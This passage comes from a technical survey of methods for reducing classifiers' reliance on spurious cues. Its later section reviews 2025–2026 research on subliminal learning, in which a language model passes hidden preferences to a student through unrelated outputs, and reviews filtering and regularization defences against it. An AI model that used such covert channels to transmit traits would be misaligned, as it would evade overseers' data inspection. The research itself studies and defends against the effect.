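| Cue-neutral, classified correctly | 8,100 | 8,100 | 81% | 27.0% |

After reweighting, hard neutral examples carry 60% of the weight and conflicting examples only 10.5%. If 200 of the hard examples are mislabeled, they make up 13% of the weighted data instead of 2%. The effective sample size is only about 2,090.

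The procedure also overcorrects the cue. Before reweighting, aligned examples outnumbered conflicting ones by seven to three. Afterwards, conflicting examples outweigh aligned ones by 4.5 to one, so the cue predicts the wrong label. A factor of about 3.7 would balance the two, but calculating it requires cue labels, and hard neutral examples would still have 26% of the weight.

The error sets in *Just Train Twice* fit this account. On MultiNLI, the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data, compared with about 16 times on Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* reports a 4.7-point gain in worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but Idrissi and colleagues found no gain, and in Kuang and colleagues' experiments the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%.

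### Hiding the core feature from the bias model

Kuang and colleagues address this by damaging the core feature in the bias model's inputs. For most images, they cut the picture into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shapes but keeps colours. When the core feature is hair colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale instead. For text, they shuffle the words. The main model still receives the original input.

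This fix recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on the coloured digits, but much less on photographs of objects with artificial corruptions such as noise. When the photograph data had no bias, ordinary training scored 67.9% and *Learning from Failure* scored 52.0%. The fix raised the latter to 57.3%, recovering about a third of the loss. On MultiNLI, it raised *Just Train Twice* from 73.0% to 75.7%, still slightly below ordinary training. It helped more on CelebA, the hair-colour benchmark, where worst-group accuracy rose from 73.1% to 81.6%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training.

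The fix requires knowing the core feature instead of the cue. Someone has to find a transformation that destroys the core feature and leaves the cue intact, which is impossible if the two are the same property of the input. For example, shuffling the words of a sentence keeps the word "not". Joshi and colleagues would call that word a necessary feature in many sentence pairs, so the bias model can still learn part of the real task from it.

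### A bias model with the wrong confidence

Even a bias model that uses only the cue can do harm if its probabilities are wrong. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, start from the decomposition that justifies the product of experts:

P(Y | X) ∝ P(Y | core) × P(Y | cue) / P(Y).

It holds if the core feature and the cue are independent given the label, which is also one of Schrouff and colleagues' conditions for successful balancing. If the product fits the training data perfectly, the main model's probabilities are proportional to P(Y | X) divided by the bias model's probabilities. With balanced labels and a correct bias model, the main model's probabilities equal P(Y | core), as intended.

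The effect of an error in the bias model is easy to calculate in log-odds, because multiplying probabilities becomes addition. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the core feature favours the correct one with log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 62%. The cue points to the same label and is right 70% of the time, so it adds 0.85, for a total of 1.35, or 79%. If the bias model gives that label 95%, training subtracts 2.94. This leaves the main model at −1.6, a probability of only 17% for the correct label, even though both the core feature and the cue favour it.

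The error has the opposite effect when the cue points to the wrong label, because the main model has learned to treat the cue as evidence against the label it suggests:

| Probability from the bias model | Main model's log-odds for the correct label, cue agrees | Cue disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| 70% (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 95% | −1.60 | 2.60 |

An underconfident bias model leaves the main model relying partly on the cue, and an overconfident one makes it treat the cue as evidence for the opposite label. Small errors don't change the answers. In this example, the main model is right in both columns as long as the bias model's probability is between 59% and 79%. Larger errors are harmless when the core evidence is stronger. If the core feature alone gave the correct label a probability above 89%, even the 95% bias model would not change the answer.

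Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this for two balanced labels. The bias model's *calibration error* is the difference between the probability it gives a label and the label's actual frequency among all inputs given that probability. Once this error exceeds a threshold, the share of inputs on which the main model agrees with the best classifier based on the core feature falls as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the core feature predicts the label with less certainty, as is common in language tasks where people disagree about the label.

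A second theorem shows that, on data like the training set, the main model departs from the best prediction exactly when the bias model gives that prediction a higher probability than the full input justifies. In the example, the bias model gives it 95% and the full input justifies only 79%, so the answer changes.

The bias models researchers were using did have this problem. Xiong and colleagues found clear calibration errors on MultiNLI, where the cue was word overlap between the sentences, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a statement's wording alone helps predict whether it is true. They recalibrate the bias model before using it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's log-odds by one number. Dividing by about 3.5 would turn the 95% in the example into 70%. Recalibration improved accuracy under distribution shift on four benchmarks covering the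 two tasks.

Calibration helps only if the cue is equally reliable across all examples where the bias model gives the same probability. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that violates this condition. One marker suggested the label, and a second indicated whether the first was useful. In 80% of the examples, the first marker matched the label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A calibrated bias model that received only the first marker would give the suggested label a probability of 79% in every example. That is right on average but much too high for the random examples.

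The main model had access to both markers and learned to counteract the bias model on the random examples. On those examples, it gave the suggested label an average of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. Clark and colleagues largely solved this by letting the main model learn how strongly to apply the bias model's prediction to each example, which raised the average to 34.5%. However, the main model can also learn to give the bias model no weight and learn the cue itself, which sometimes happened on other datasets.

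### Reliance that moves to another cue

A correct model of one cue does not protect against the others. For *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two cues each. The targeted cue was a particular number or word, and the hidden cue was a match between the two halves of the input. They supplied the exact location of the targeted cue, so errors in finding it cannot explain the results. They trained the language model BERT with and without debiasing.

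The table shows their results for reweighting. The scores for the cues give the probability that a prediction agrees with the label the cue suggests, so a model that ignores the cue scores about 0.5. Accuracy is for test examples with neither cue:

| Task | Targeted cue, before → after | Hidden cue, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
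| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Test sums for divisibility | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 99.7% |
| Resolve a pronoun by common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

In every task, debiasing removed the targeted cue but increased reliance on the hidden one. The product of experts did the same. A practitioner who tested only for the targeted cue would conclude that debiasing had worked.

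On divisibility and pronouns, the two tasks that BERT could not solve, the debiased model followed the hidden cue almost every time. Its accuracy without the cues stayed near chance, so the hidden cue was the only useful feature left. But the model also relied on the hidden cue in a task it could solve. It solved the logical task almost perfectly when neither cue was present, yet its predictions still followed the hidden cue 90% of the time.

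Confidence regularization, the third method Ravichander and colleagues tried, trains the main model to be less certain on examples where the bias model is confident. It increased reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, so their conclusion that debiasing consistently increases this reliance does not hold for this method. It was also less thorough at removing the targeted cue from several tasks.

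They then removed the hidden cue from the data to test whether debiasing would teach the task itself. Reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5% on the simplest number task. On the other five, accuracy rose by at most about a percentage point, and on the logical task it fell by almost ten. These datasets are artificial, and real ones usually have more than two cues. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a model starts using the core feature once a known cue stops being useful.

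### Finding the groups in a trained model

Methods that use early errors also depend on when those errors are collected. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of spuriousity*, point out that a misclassified example need not conflict with the cue, and that a fully trained network may have no errors left to use. Recent methods therefore look for other traces of the cue in a trained model. Each still has to assume something about the cue, because the pooled data alone are not enough to tell it apart from the core feature.

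In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurs each training image and records whether the trained network's prediction changes. Kumar reasons that the network classifies cue-aligned images by a shared rule but memorizes cue-conflicting ones individually, and that memorized predictions change more easily. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in the two conflicting groups, but for 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

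Kumar split each class into images whose predictions changed and images whose predictions did not, then retrained with equal weight on the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

The correction is only partial because 293 of the 462 flagged images are cue-aligned. Reweighting lowers the share of the weighted data in which the background matches the bird from 95% to about 78%, whereas reweighting with the true groups would lower it to 50%. Kumar considers these false positives fairly harmless. They do little direct damage on Waterbirds, but in a dataset with mostly neutral examples they could receive most of the weight, as in the invented case.

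The method needs neither cue labels nor a choice of when to stop training, but it assumes that the cue survives blurring better than the details the network memorized. A background cue survives because blurring keeps coarse structure and colour. A fine texture cue might not survive, and the cue-aligned images could then be the fragile ones. The evidence so far is one run on one dataset with one blur size.

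Le and colleagues assume that images with the same cue lie close together in the network's internal representation. They clustered CelebA images by their representations in a network trained to recognize blond hair, without gender labels. With eight clusters, 97.3% of images matched the majority gender of their cluster, and 97.0% matched its majority hair label.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a simpler test. They compute the centre of each class in the representation and flag an example if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own. For a simplified model with two classes, they prove that this separates cue-aligned from cue-conflicting examples perfectly when

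B² × (2ρ − 1) > 1,

where ρ is the share of examples whose cue agrees with the label and B is the strength of the cue relative to the core feature. (The paper states the condition in squared form.) This closely resembles Fazla and Hashemi's condition for a cue to dominate early training. If the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only 1.05 times as strong as the core feature. At 60% it must be 2.2 times as strong, and at 55% more than three times.

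Below that limit, no example in the simplified model crosses to the other side, so the method finds nothing. In a real dataset, some examples would cross anyway because they are unusual or mislabelled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

**Agreement across representations.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extend this approach with several other pretrained networks, since a cue that is hard to see in one representation may be clearer in another:

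1. Each network flags the examples that lie closer to another class's centre in its own representation.
2. For each set of flagged examples, the method learns how to shrink the features of the original model so that flagged and unflagged examples of the same class move closer together.
3. It keeps an example only if the original model's representation also placed it nearer the wrong class, and the shrinking moves it back to the right one.
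4. It combines these examples into sampling weights and retrains only the last layer.

On CelebA, this reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84.3% when only the original representation proposed examples. Replacing the other networks' proposals with random ones lowered it to 75.3%, so the extra networks do contribute information. The table gives worst-group accuracy as the paper lists it:

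| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Distance to class centres (2025) | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% |
| Agreement across representations (2026) | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% |
| GroupDRO | For training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The Waterbirds results probably overstate how well the two newer methods work. Both fit their corrections on validation images that are already balanced on the cue, with each type of bird appearing equally often on land and on water. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set has roughly the same correlation as its training set.

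The 2026 method can also help with several attributes at once. On emotional speech recordings, a single model improved worst-group accuracy under all five groupings of the speakers by sex, race and age, from 59.6% to 67.0% on average. But the method can only retrain on core features the original network has already learned. It also considers only examples nearer the wrong class in that network's representation, so it can miss a cue too weak to move examples there. On MultiNLI, where the cue is rare, it is 2.4 points behind GroupDRO, which uses the cue labels.

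## Deleting examples without knowing the cue

Methods that infer groups from a trained model tend to miss weak or rare cues. Pruning means deleting some training examples and training normally on the rest. It can reduce reliance on such a cue even when no one knows what the cue is. It assumes that a small share of the examples causes most of the model's reliance on the cue, and that a score can identify those examples.

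### Eyeglasses as a weak cue

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network to label celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as male or female. In the training set, 10% of the male images and none of the female images showed eyeglasses. This was enough to substantially lower the network's accuracy on women with glasses.

Error-based methods such as *Just Train Twice* cannot tell which images contain the glasses cue, because those images are about as difficult for the network as the rest. When Mulchandani and Kim sorted the training images by difficulty, images with glasses appeared about equally often at every level. The same was true when half of the male images had glasses.

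They measure an image's difficulty by the size of the network's error on it early in training, ‖p − y‖, a score called EL2N. Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label. With two classes, an image scores 0.07 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and 0.99 if it gives that label 30%.

### Why a few hard examples matter most

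Mulchandani and Kim used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, to separate the difficulty of the core feature from the effect of the cue. They scored the original images, then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class (0.2% of the training set). They drew the same line on every test image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

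When the line was on the 100 hardest images of the class, the network misclassified nearly all of these test images. When the line was on the 100 easiest, the network misclassified almost none, even with a wider line. In the easy case, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped. Between these two extremes, reliance on the line grew faster than the difficulty of the marked images.

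The likely reason is that an example affects training less once the model classifies it confidently. With the usual loss, the gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. If the core feature alone gives the correct label a probability of 99% on an easy image and 30% on a hard one, the hard image's gradient is about 70 times as large. The network can still reduce its loss on the hard image by using the line.

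The researchers repeated the test on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark. They removed all examples with negation words, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 1.04% when those 100 were the hardest contradictions and 55.22% when they were the easiest, compared with 67.42% when the word was not added in training. The 12-point drop with the easiest examples suggests that they contribute a little to the spurious correlation, although Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to it.

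Deleting images from the eyeglasses dataset gave a similar result. When the researchers deleted the hardest tenth of the male images with glasses, accuracy on women with glasses largely recovered. Deleting the easiest 97% brought no improvement, so the hardest 3% were enough to teach the cue. If 500 of 5,000 male images had glasses, that would be just 15 images. (The paper's appendix lists 2,500 male images with glasses instead of 500, which would make it 75.)

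Unlike that experiment, the practical method doesn't use labels for the glasses. Because images with the cue are equally common at every level of difficulty, deleting the hardest tenth of each class also deletes about the hardest tenth of the images with the cue. However, most of the deleted images are harmless. In a class of 5,000 images, 500 of which have the cue, the method deletes 500 images to remove about 50 that have it.

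Mulchandani and Kim found that this blind pruning improved worst-group accuracy on the eyeglasses task. It also led a network to mistake fewer dog sleds for skis, and both classes share snowy backgrounds. They did not tune the method on data with cue labels, which most methods in the previous section need.

### Strong cues reverse the ranking

The same pruning can be harmful when the cue is strong. A strong cue lowers the network's error even on images whose core feature is hard to learn, so images with the cue move to the easy end of the ranking. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the line caused the network to misclassify 58% of test images, almost all the training images with the line were in the easier half. In a version where the line caused it to misclassify 13.76%, they were spread evenly across the ranking.

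In Waterbirds, the 184 landbirds on water are 5.0% of the landbirds, and the 56 waterbirds on land are 5.0% of the waterbirds. In the worst case, these cue-conflicting images would be the hardest in their class, and deleting the hardest 5% of each class would remove essentially all of them. The background would then predict the label perfectly, and no reweighting of the remaining images could correct that.

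For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore go back to using group labels and delete the hardest examples only within the groups that carry the cue associated with their class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds, where they also equalized the class sizes, and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, close to the 77.7% they list for GroupDRO.

MultiNLI also shows that a rare cue can be strong. Few of its examples contain negation words, but almost half of those that do are in the easiest quarter of the dataset, and only 15% are in the hardest quarter. A practitioner who knew only that the cue was rare might choose blind pruning and delete the wrong examples. Checking whether examples with the cue are spread evenly across difficulty levels requires cue labels for at least a sample of the data.

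Without such a check, it is hard to predict which examples to keep. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared ways of choosing a subset on ten benchmarks. These are some of the worst-group accuracies after keeping 40% of the data, with difficulty measured by EL2N:

| Dataset | Hardest examples kept | Random examples kept | Easiest examples kept |
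|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 87.2% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.0% | 77.4% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 46.0% | 60.5% | 46.0% |
| CelebA hair colour | 38.3% | 58.9% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples helps on Waterbirds but hurts on CelebA. On the two text datasets, random deletion beats both alternatives. The cue may not explain every difference, because average accuracy also fell by more than ten points in some of these cases.

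Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a less biased subset does not guarantee a more robust model. In small subsets with a fixed number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples within each group produced models that performed worse than choosing at random. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones, and leaving out the hardest 3% often helped when the subset was very small.

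### Separate scores for the cue and the core feature

A single difficulty score mixes two properties that call for different decisions. An example with a misleading cue is worth keeping, while one with a helpful cue and a hard core feature is worth deleting. Fazla and Hashemi therefore compute two scores:

1. They train a bias model and, after each pass through the data, weight every example by exp(−loss/median loss). Examples that the model already classifies well then count more, which strengthens its reliance on the cue.
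2. They freeze this model and train a second one in combination with it, much as in Clark and colleagues' product of experts, so that the second model concentrates on the core feature.
3. They average each model's loss on an example over the course of training. The bias model's average measures the difficulty of the cue, and the second model's measures the difficulty of the core feature.
4. They first keep examples with a high cue score, which should be the cue-conflicting ones. They fill the remaining places with cue-aligned examples whose core feature is easy or, if the subset is small, with examples from the whole range of core difficulty.

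The averages are a cheap proxy for memorization, or how much a model's prediction on an example depends on having trained on that example.

On Waterbirds, keeping 10% of the data leaves about 480 images, and the full dataset has 240 cue-conflicting ones. If the cue score worked perfectly, half of the selected images would therefore be cue-conflicting, and the background would match the bird no more often than it failed to. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.7% for a group-balanced subset of the same size and 62.2% for a random one. The scores thus do roughly what balancing does, without cue labels. (The paper's table implies a gain over ordinary training of 10.76 points, slightly less than the 11.33 it gives elsewhere.)

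However, the method is built for strong cues. In the eyeglasses task, 10% of the male images and none of the female images show glasses. If the classes are equal in size, predicting "male" from glasses and "female" from their absence would be right for 55% of images. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, the glasses would then need ten times the signal strength of the core feature to dominate early training. Their theory does not strictly cover such an uneven case, but the calculation suggests that the bias model would mostly learn to recognize faces, so its score would be a poor guide to the cue.

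### Deletion by data attribution

Data attribution estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions, so it can be used to look for harmful examples directly instead of inferring harm from their difficulty. An early abstract, *Better than Balancing*, proposed using it to delete the examples behind a spurious correlation. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) developed a full method in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*.

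They approximate the model's margin on a validation example as a sum of contributions, one from each training example. Here the margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. They average the contributions over each validation group g to get τ(g)ᵢ, the effect of training example i on that group. The example's overall score is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(loss_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(loss_g),

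which gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. They delete every example with a negative score.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.2 and weights of 79% and 21%. A training example that lowers the first group's margin by 0.02 and raises the second's by 0.03 gets a score of about −0.01, so the method deletes it even though its unweighted effect is positive.

On a CelebA task where gender is a cue for age, Jain and colleagues had about 40,000 cue-aligned images and 10,000 cue-conflicting ones. Balancing by deletion would discard 30,000 images, while their method discarded only about 10,000. Their method's worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for balancing by deletion and 56.7% for ordinary training. Reweighting with group labels also reached 75.6%, so the method's advantage was in the number of images it kept and the labels it required.

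Some of the gain may come from removing mislabelled images rather than the cue. The lowest-scoring subgroups included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of those images were mislabelled. When the researchers deleted five such subgroups entirely, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%, a gain of more than half the full improvement.

The method needs group labels only in the validation set, but someone must already have identified the cue to provide them. A second version derives approximate groups from the main direction of variation in the attribution scores. It reached 76.0% on the age task and 81.0% on Waterbirds, where the version with validation labels reached 87.2%. On MultiNLI, though, the researchers chose the direction by looking for one that separated examples with negation from those without.

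Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has no general solution without group information. For any classifier that makes mistakes, someone could define a group containing only those mistakes, and the classifier's accuracy on that group would be zero. The automatic version therefore relies on the assumption that important groups depend on distinct sets of training examples. On the large ImageNet photo collection, it found plausible groups, such as pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, with and without a person holding it.

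### Pruning can create a bias

Deletion can also harm a dataset that has no spurious cue. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) studied differences in accuracy between classes, which they call classification bias. The pruning method Dynamic Uncertainty had some of the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but it deleted some classes entirely when it kept only 10% of the images.

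Their remedy sets a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate, then deletes examples from the class at random to meet that quota. When they halved CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points.

A simple model shows why it matters that examples are deleted at random. Two classes lie on a line with centres at −1 and 1, and the second is twice as spread out. With equal class sizes, the best boundary misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. Randomly deleting half of the first class moves the boundary so that both error rates are 9.1%. Deleting the most typical examples near each centre also removes more of the first class than of the second, but it barely moves the boundary because the examples around the boundary remain.

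Vysogorets and colleagues also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, apparently by setting quotas for groups instead of classes, which would again require cue labels. If nobody has identified the cue, a practitioner can check whether pruning has lowered accuracy on any class, but can't do the same for groups.

### Traits with no readable trace

All these methods assume that only some examples cause the problem. Text from another language model can break this assumption. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output never refers to the trait.

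*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They used a prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

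When a cue such as an image's background agrees with the label in some images and conflicts with it in others, a practitioner can change the proportions. That is not possible here, because every number sequence in the dataset comes from the owl-loving teacher and none counts as evidence against owls.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from the original work that helps explain the effect. If teacher and student share the same base weights, a small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The simplest case uses a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's and student's weights, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a gradient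 step changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

The argument does not depend on what the data mean. It also covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee that any particular trait will become visible.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect survives when someone else fixes the meaning of the text. They gave the teacher 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and instructed it to paraphrase them faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the meaning, and the researchers discarded anything at or below 0.95, along with paraphrases containing words related to the animal. They then trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. In another test, the original sentences were hostile to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows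 how much more often these students chose the animal than students of a neutral teacher did:

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

A stricter check of the dolphin and eagle data rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, so obvious filtering mistakes are unlikely to explain the large effects. The small effects are less certain because the significance tests measure variation across 50 questions about favourite animals, not across newly generated datasets. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that results can vary considerably between generated datasets.

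Nief and colleagues also question how robust the phenomenon is. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of changing all of them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. After one training run, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt it had seen in training but in 12.9% with no prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

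Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student throughout, and the original experiment found little or no transfer between different models. More recent work suggests that such transfer is possible but usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different initial weights, even when they had also been trained on different text. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

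*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to induce a trait. The vectors reliably improved a model's fit to text from its own trait-bearing version, but less reliably to text from another model. When an animal's vector failed to induce a preference for that animal, the preference also tended not to transfer, which may explain some of the variation between animals.

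### Filtering by influence

Since the content gives no warning, attribution might be a better filter. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on number sequences with three models and three animals per model. They used three attribution methods to rank the sequences and the tokens within them by estimated effect on the student's preference. They then trained students with the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked parts removed.

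The best method, EK-FAC, worked well for one Qwen model and a preference for dogs. Training on the highest-ranked 30% of sequences produced the full effect, and students trained on only the lowest-ranked sequences named dogs less often than the original model did. The separation was much weaker for elephants.

To compare the cases, the researchers trained separate students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of the data. They divided the difference in preference between them by the effect of training on the full dataset, so a score of 0 means the ranking was useless and 1 means the difference was as large as the full effect. EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases when it ranked tokens, but its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of them when it ranked whole sequences. Deleting whole examples is therefore unreliable, probably because the influential tokens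 are few and scattered across many sequences.

The strongest token filter overall used *divergence tokens*, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These make up about 10% of the tokens. Finding them requires several alternative teachers, which someone given only the finished dataset would not have. Attribution has a similar limitation because it ranks examples by their influence on a chosen behaviour, so someone has to suspect a preference for dogs before using it to find the examples responsible.

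Rewording the data does not reliably help either. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, paraphrased the questions in a set of mathematics problems, but the students often still acquired the preference from the teacher's answers. The researchers had more success changing the training procedure to penalize the student for moving away from its original predictions, especially early in training. This reduced the average increase in the probability of naming the animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points on number sequences, and from 3.32 to 0.85 points on the mathematics problems, where it preserved most of the improvement in accuracy.

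Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences require someone to know the trait, although this penalty does not seem to. Their own method removes a direction from the trained weights. It also does not require knowing the trait in advance, but like the penalty, it leaves the data unchanged.

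## Editing some cues and leaving others

Unlike reweighting and deletion, editing can create examples that contradict the cue. Suppose someone replaces the background of every Waterbirds image with land or water, chosen by a coin toss, and keeps the label. The background then matches the bird in about half of the images, so it no longer helps a model predict the label.

Randomly editing a cue also removes more correlations than balancing does. Balancing makes the cue independent of the label but can make it correlate with the core feature, as in the invented example of the two review websites. Replacing the marker in each review with that of a randomly chosen site would make the marker independent of both the vote and the quality of the writing.

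*Coverage* is the set of spurious cues that the available edits randomize. When coverage is complete, only the core feature still predicts the label. The best classifier then uses only that feature, so its accuracy stays the same however the cues behave in deployment. If the core feature is an imperfect predictor, ignoring the cues lowers accuracy somewhat on data like the training set, where they carry information. Coverage is usually partial, because nobody can edit a cue they have not thought of and some known cues are hard to edit.

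### Two cues in pictures of cars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study what happens when a repair targets only one of two cues. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The training set has 4,000 images of each type of car, which rules out class imbalance as an explanation for the results. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of these images, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in only 0.25%, or 20 images.

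They measured how far accuracy falls, compared with data like the training set, when one or both cues are *reversed*, meaning that they point to the wrong label. The changes are in percentage points:

| Method | Cue labels used | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
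| GroupDRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| GroupDRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for one cue at least doubled the loss from the other. However, accuracy with both cues reversed improved in every row, so accuracy rose for the worst group even when it fell for another. Using labels for both cues reduced all three losses. Subsampling with both labels did too, but it lowered accuracy on data like the training set to 71.1%, probably because eight equal groups leave only about 80 images.

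Methods that infer the cue had the same problem, and which cue they missed depended on when they inferred it. An ordinary network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, but less on the background and more on the object after two. When *Just Train Twice* took its error set after one pass, the background loss shrank to 8.1 points and the object loss grew to 13.3. When it took the error set after two, the background loss grew to 23.3 and the object loss shrank to 5.3.

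The evidence that edits have this side effect is weaker. One existing editing method removed the object loss on UrbanCars, but the background loss grew only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Li and colleagues also studied ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose. When the researchers edited the texture of the training images, the watermark's benefit for cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase is only three images. Editing the watermark itself hardly affected reliance on the background, with a loss of 5.34 points instead of 5.19.

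Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, edits every known cue. Edits can interfere with one another, since changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more, so the method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and uses that estimate to weight the predictions. On UrbanCars, the method kept all three losses below six points, but it requires someone to know both cues and have an edit for each.

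### An additive rule for partial coverage

Li and colleagues called for a theory of these side effects. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives one for a simple linear model. The two labels are equally common, and the core feature and the cues are independent of one another within each class. The strength of a feature that agrees with the label with probability p is its log-odds,

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

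Because the features are independent within each class, their log-odds add up, and logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these strengths. A randomized cue agrees with the label half the time, so its strength is ln(1) = 0 and it has no effect on the prediction. For an example whose core feature points to the correct label, the score in favour of that label is therefore

M = s_core + (strengths of uncovered cues that agree) − (strengths of uncovered cues that disagree).

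The classifier is right when M is positive. Suppose that the core feature is 90% reliable, cue A 95% and cue B 85%, which gives strengths of 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The scores are:

| Edited cues | Neither reversed | Only A reversed | Only B reversed | Both reversed | Accuracy on data like the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 | 0.99 | 3.41 | −2.47 | 97.4% |
| Only B | 5.14 | −0.74 | 5.14 | −0.74 | 95% |
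| Only A | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |

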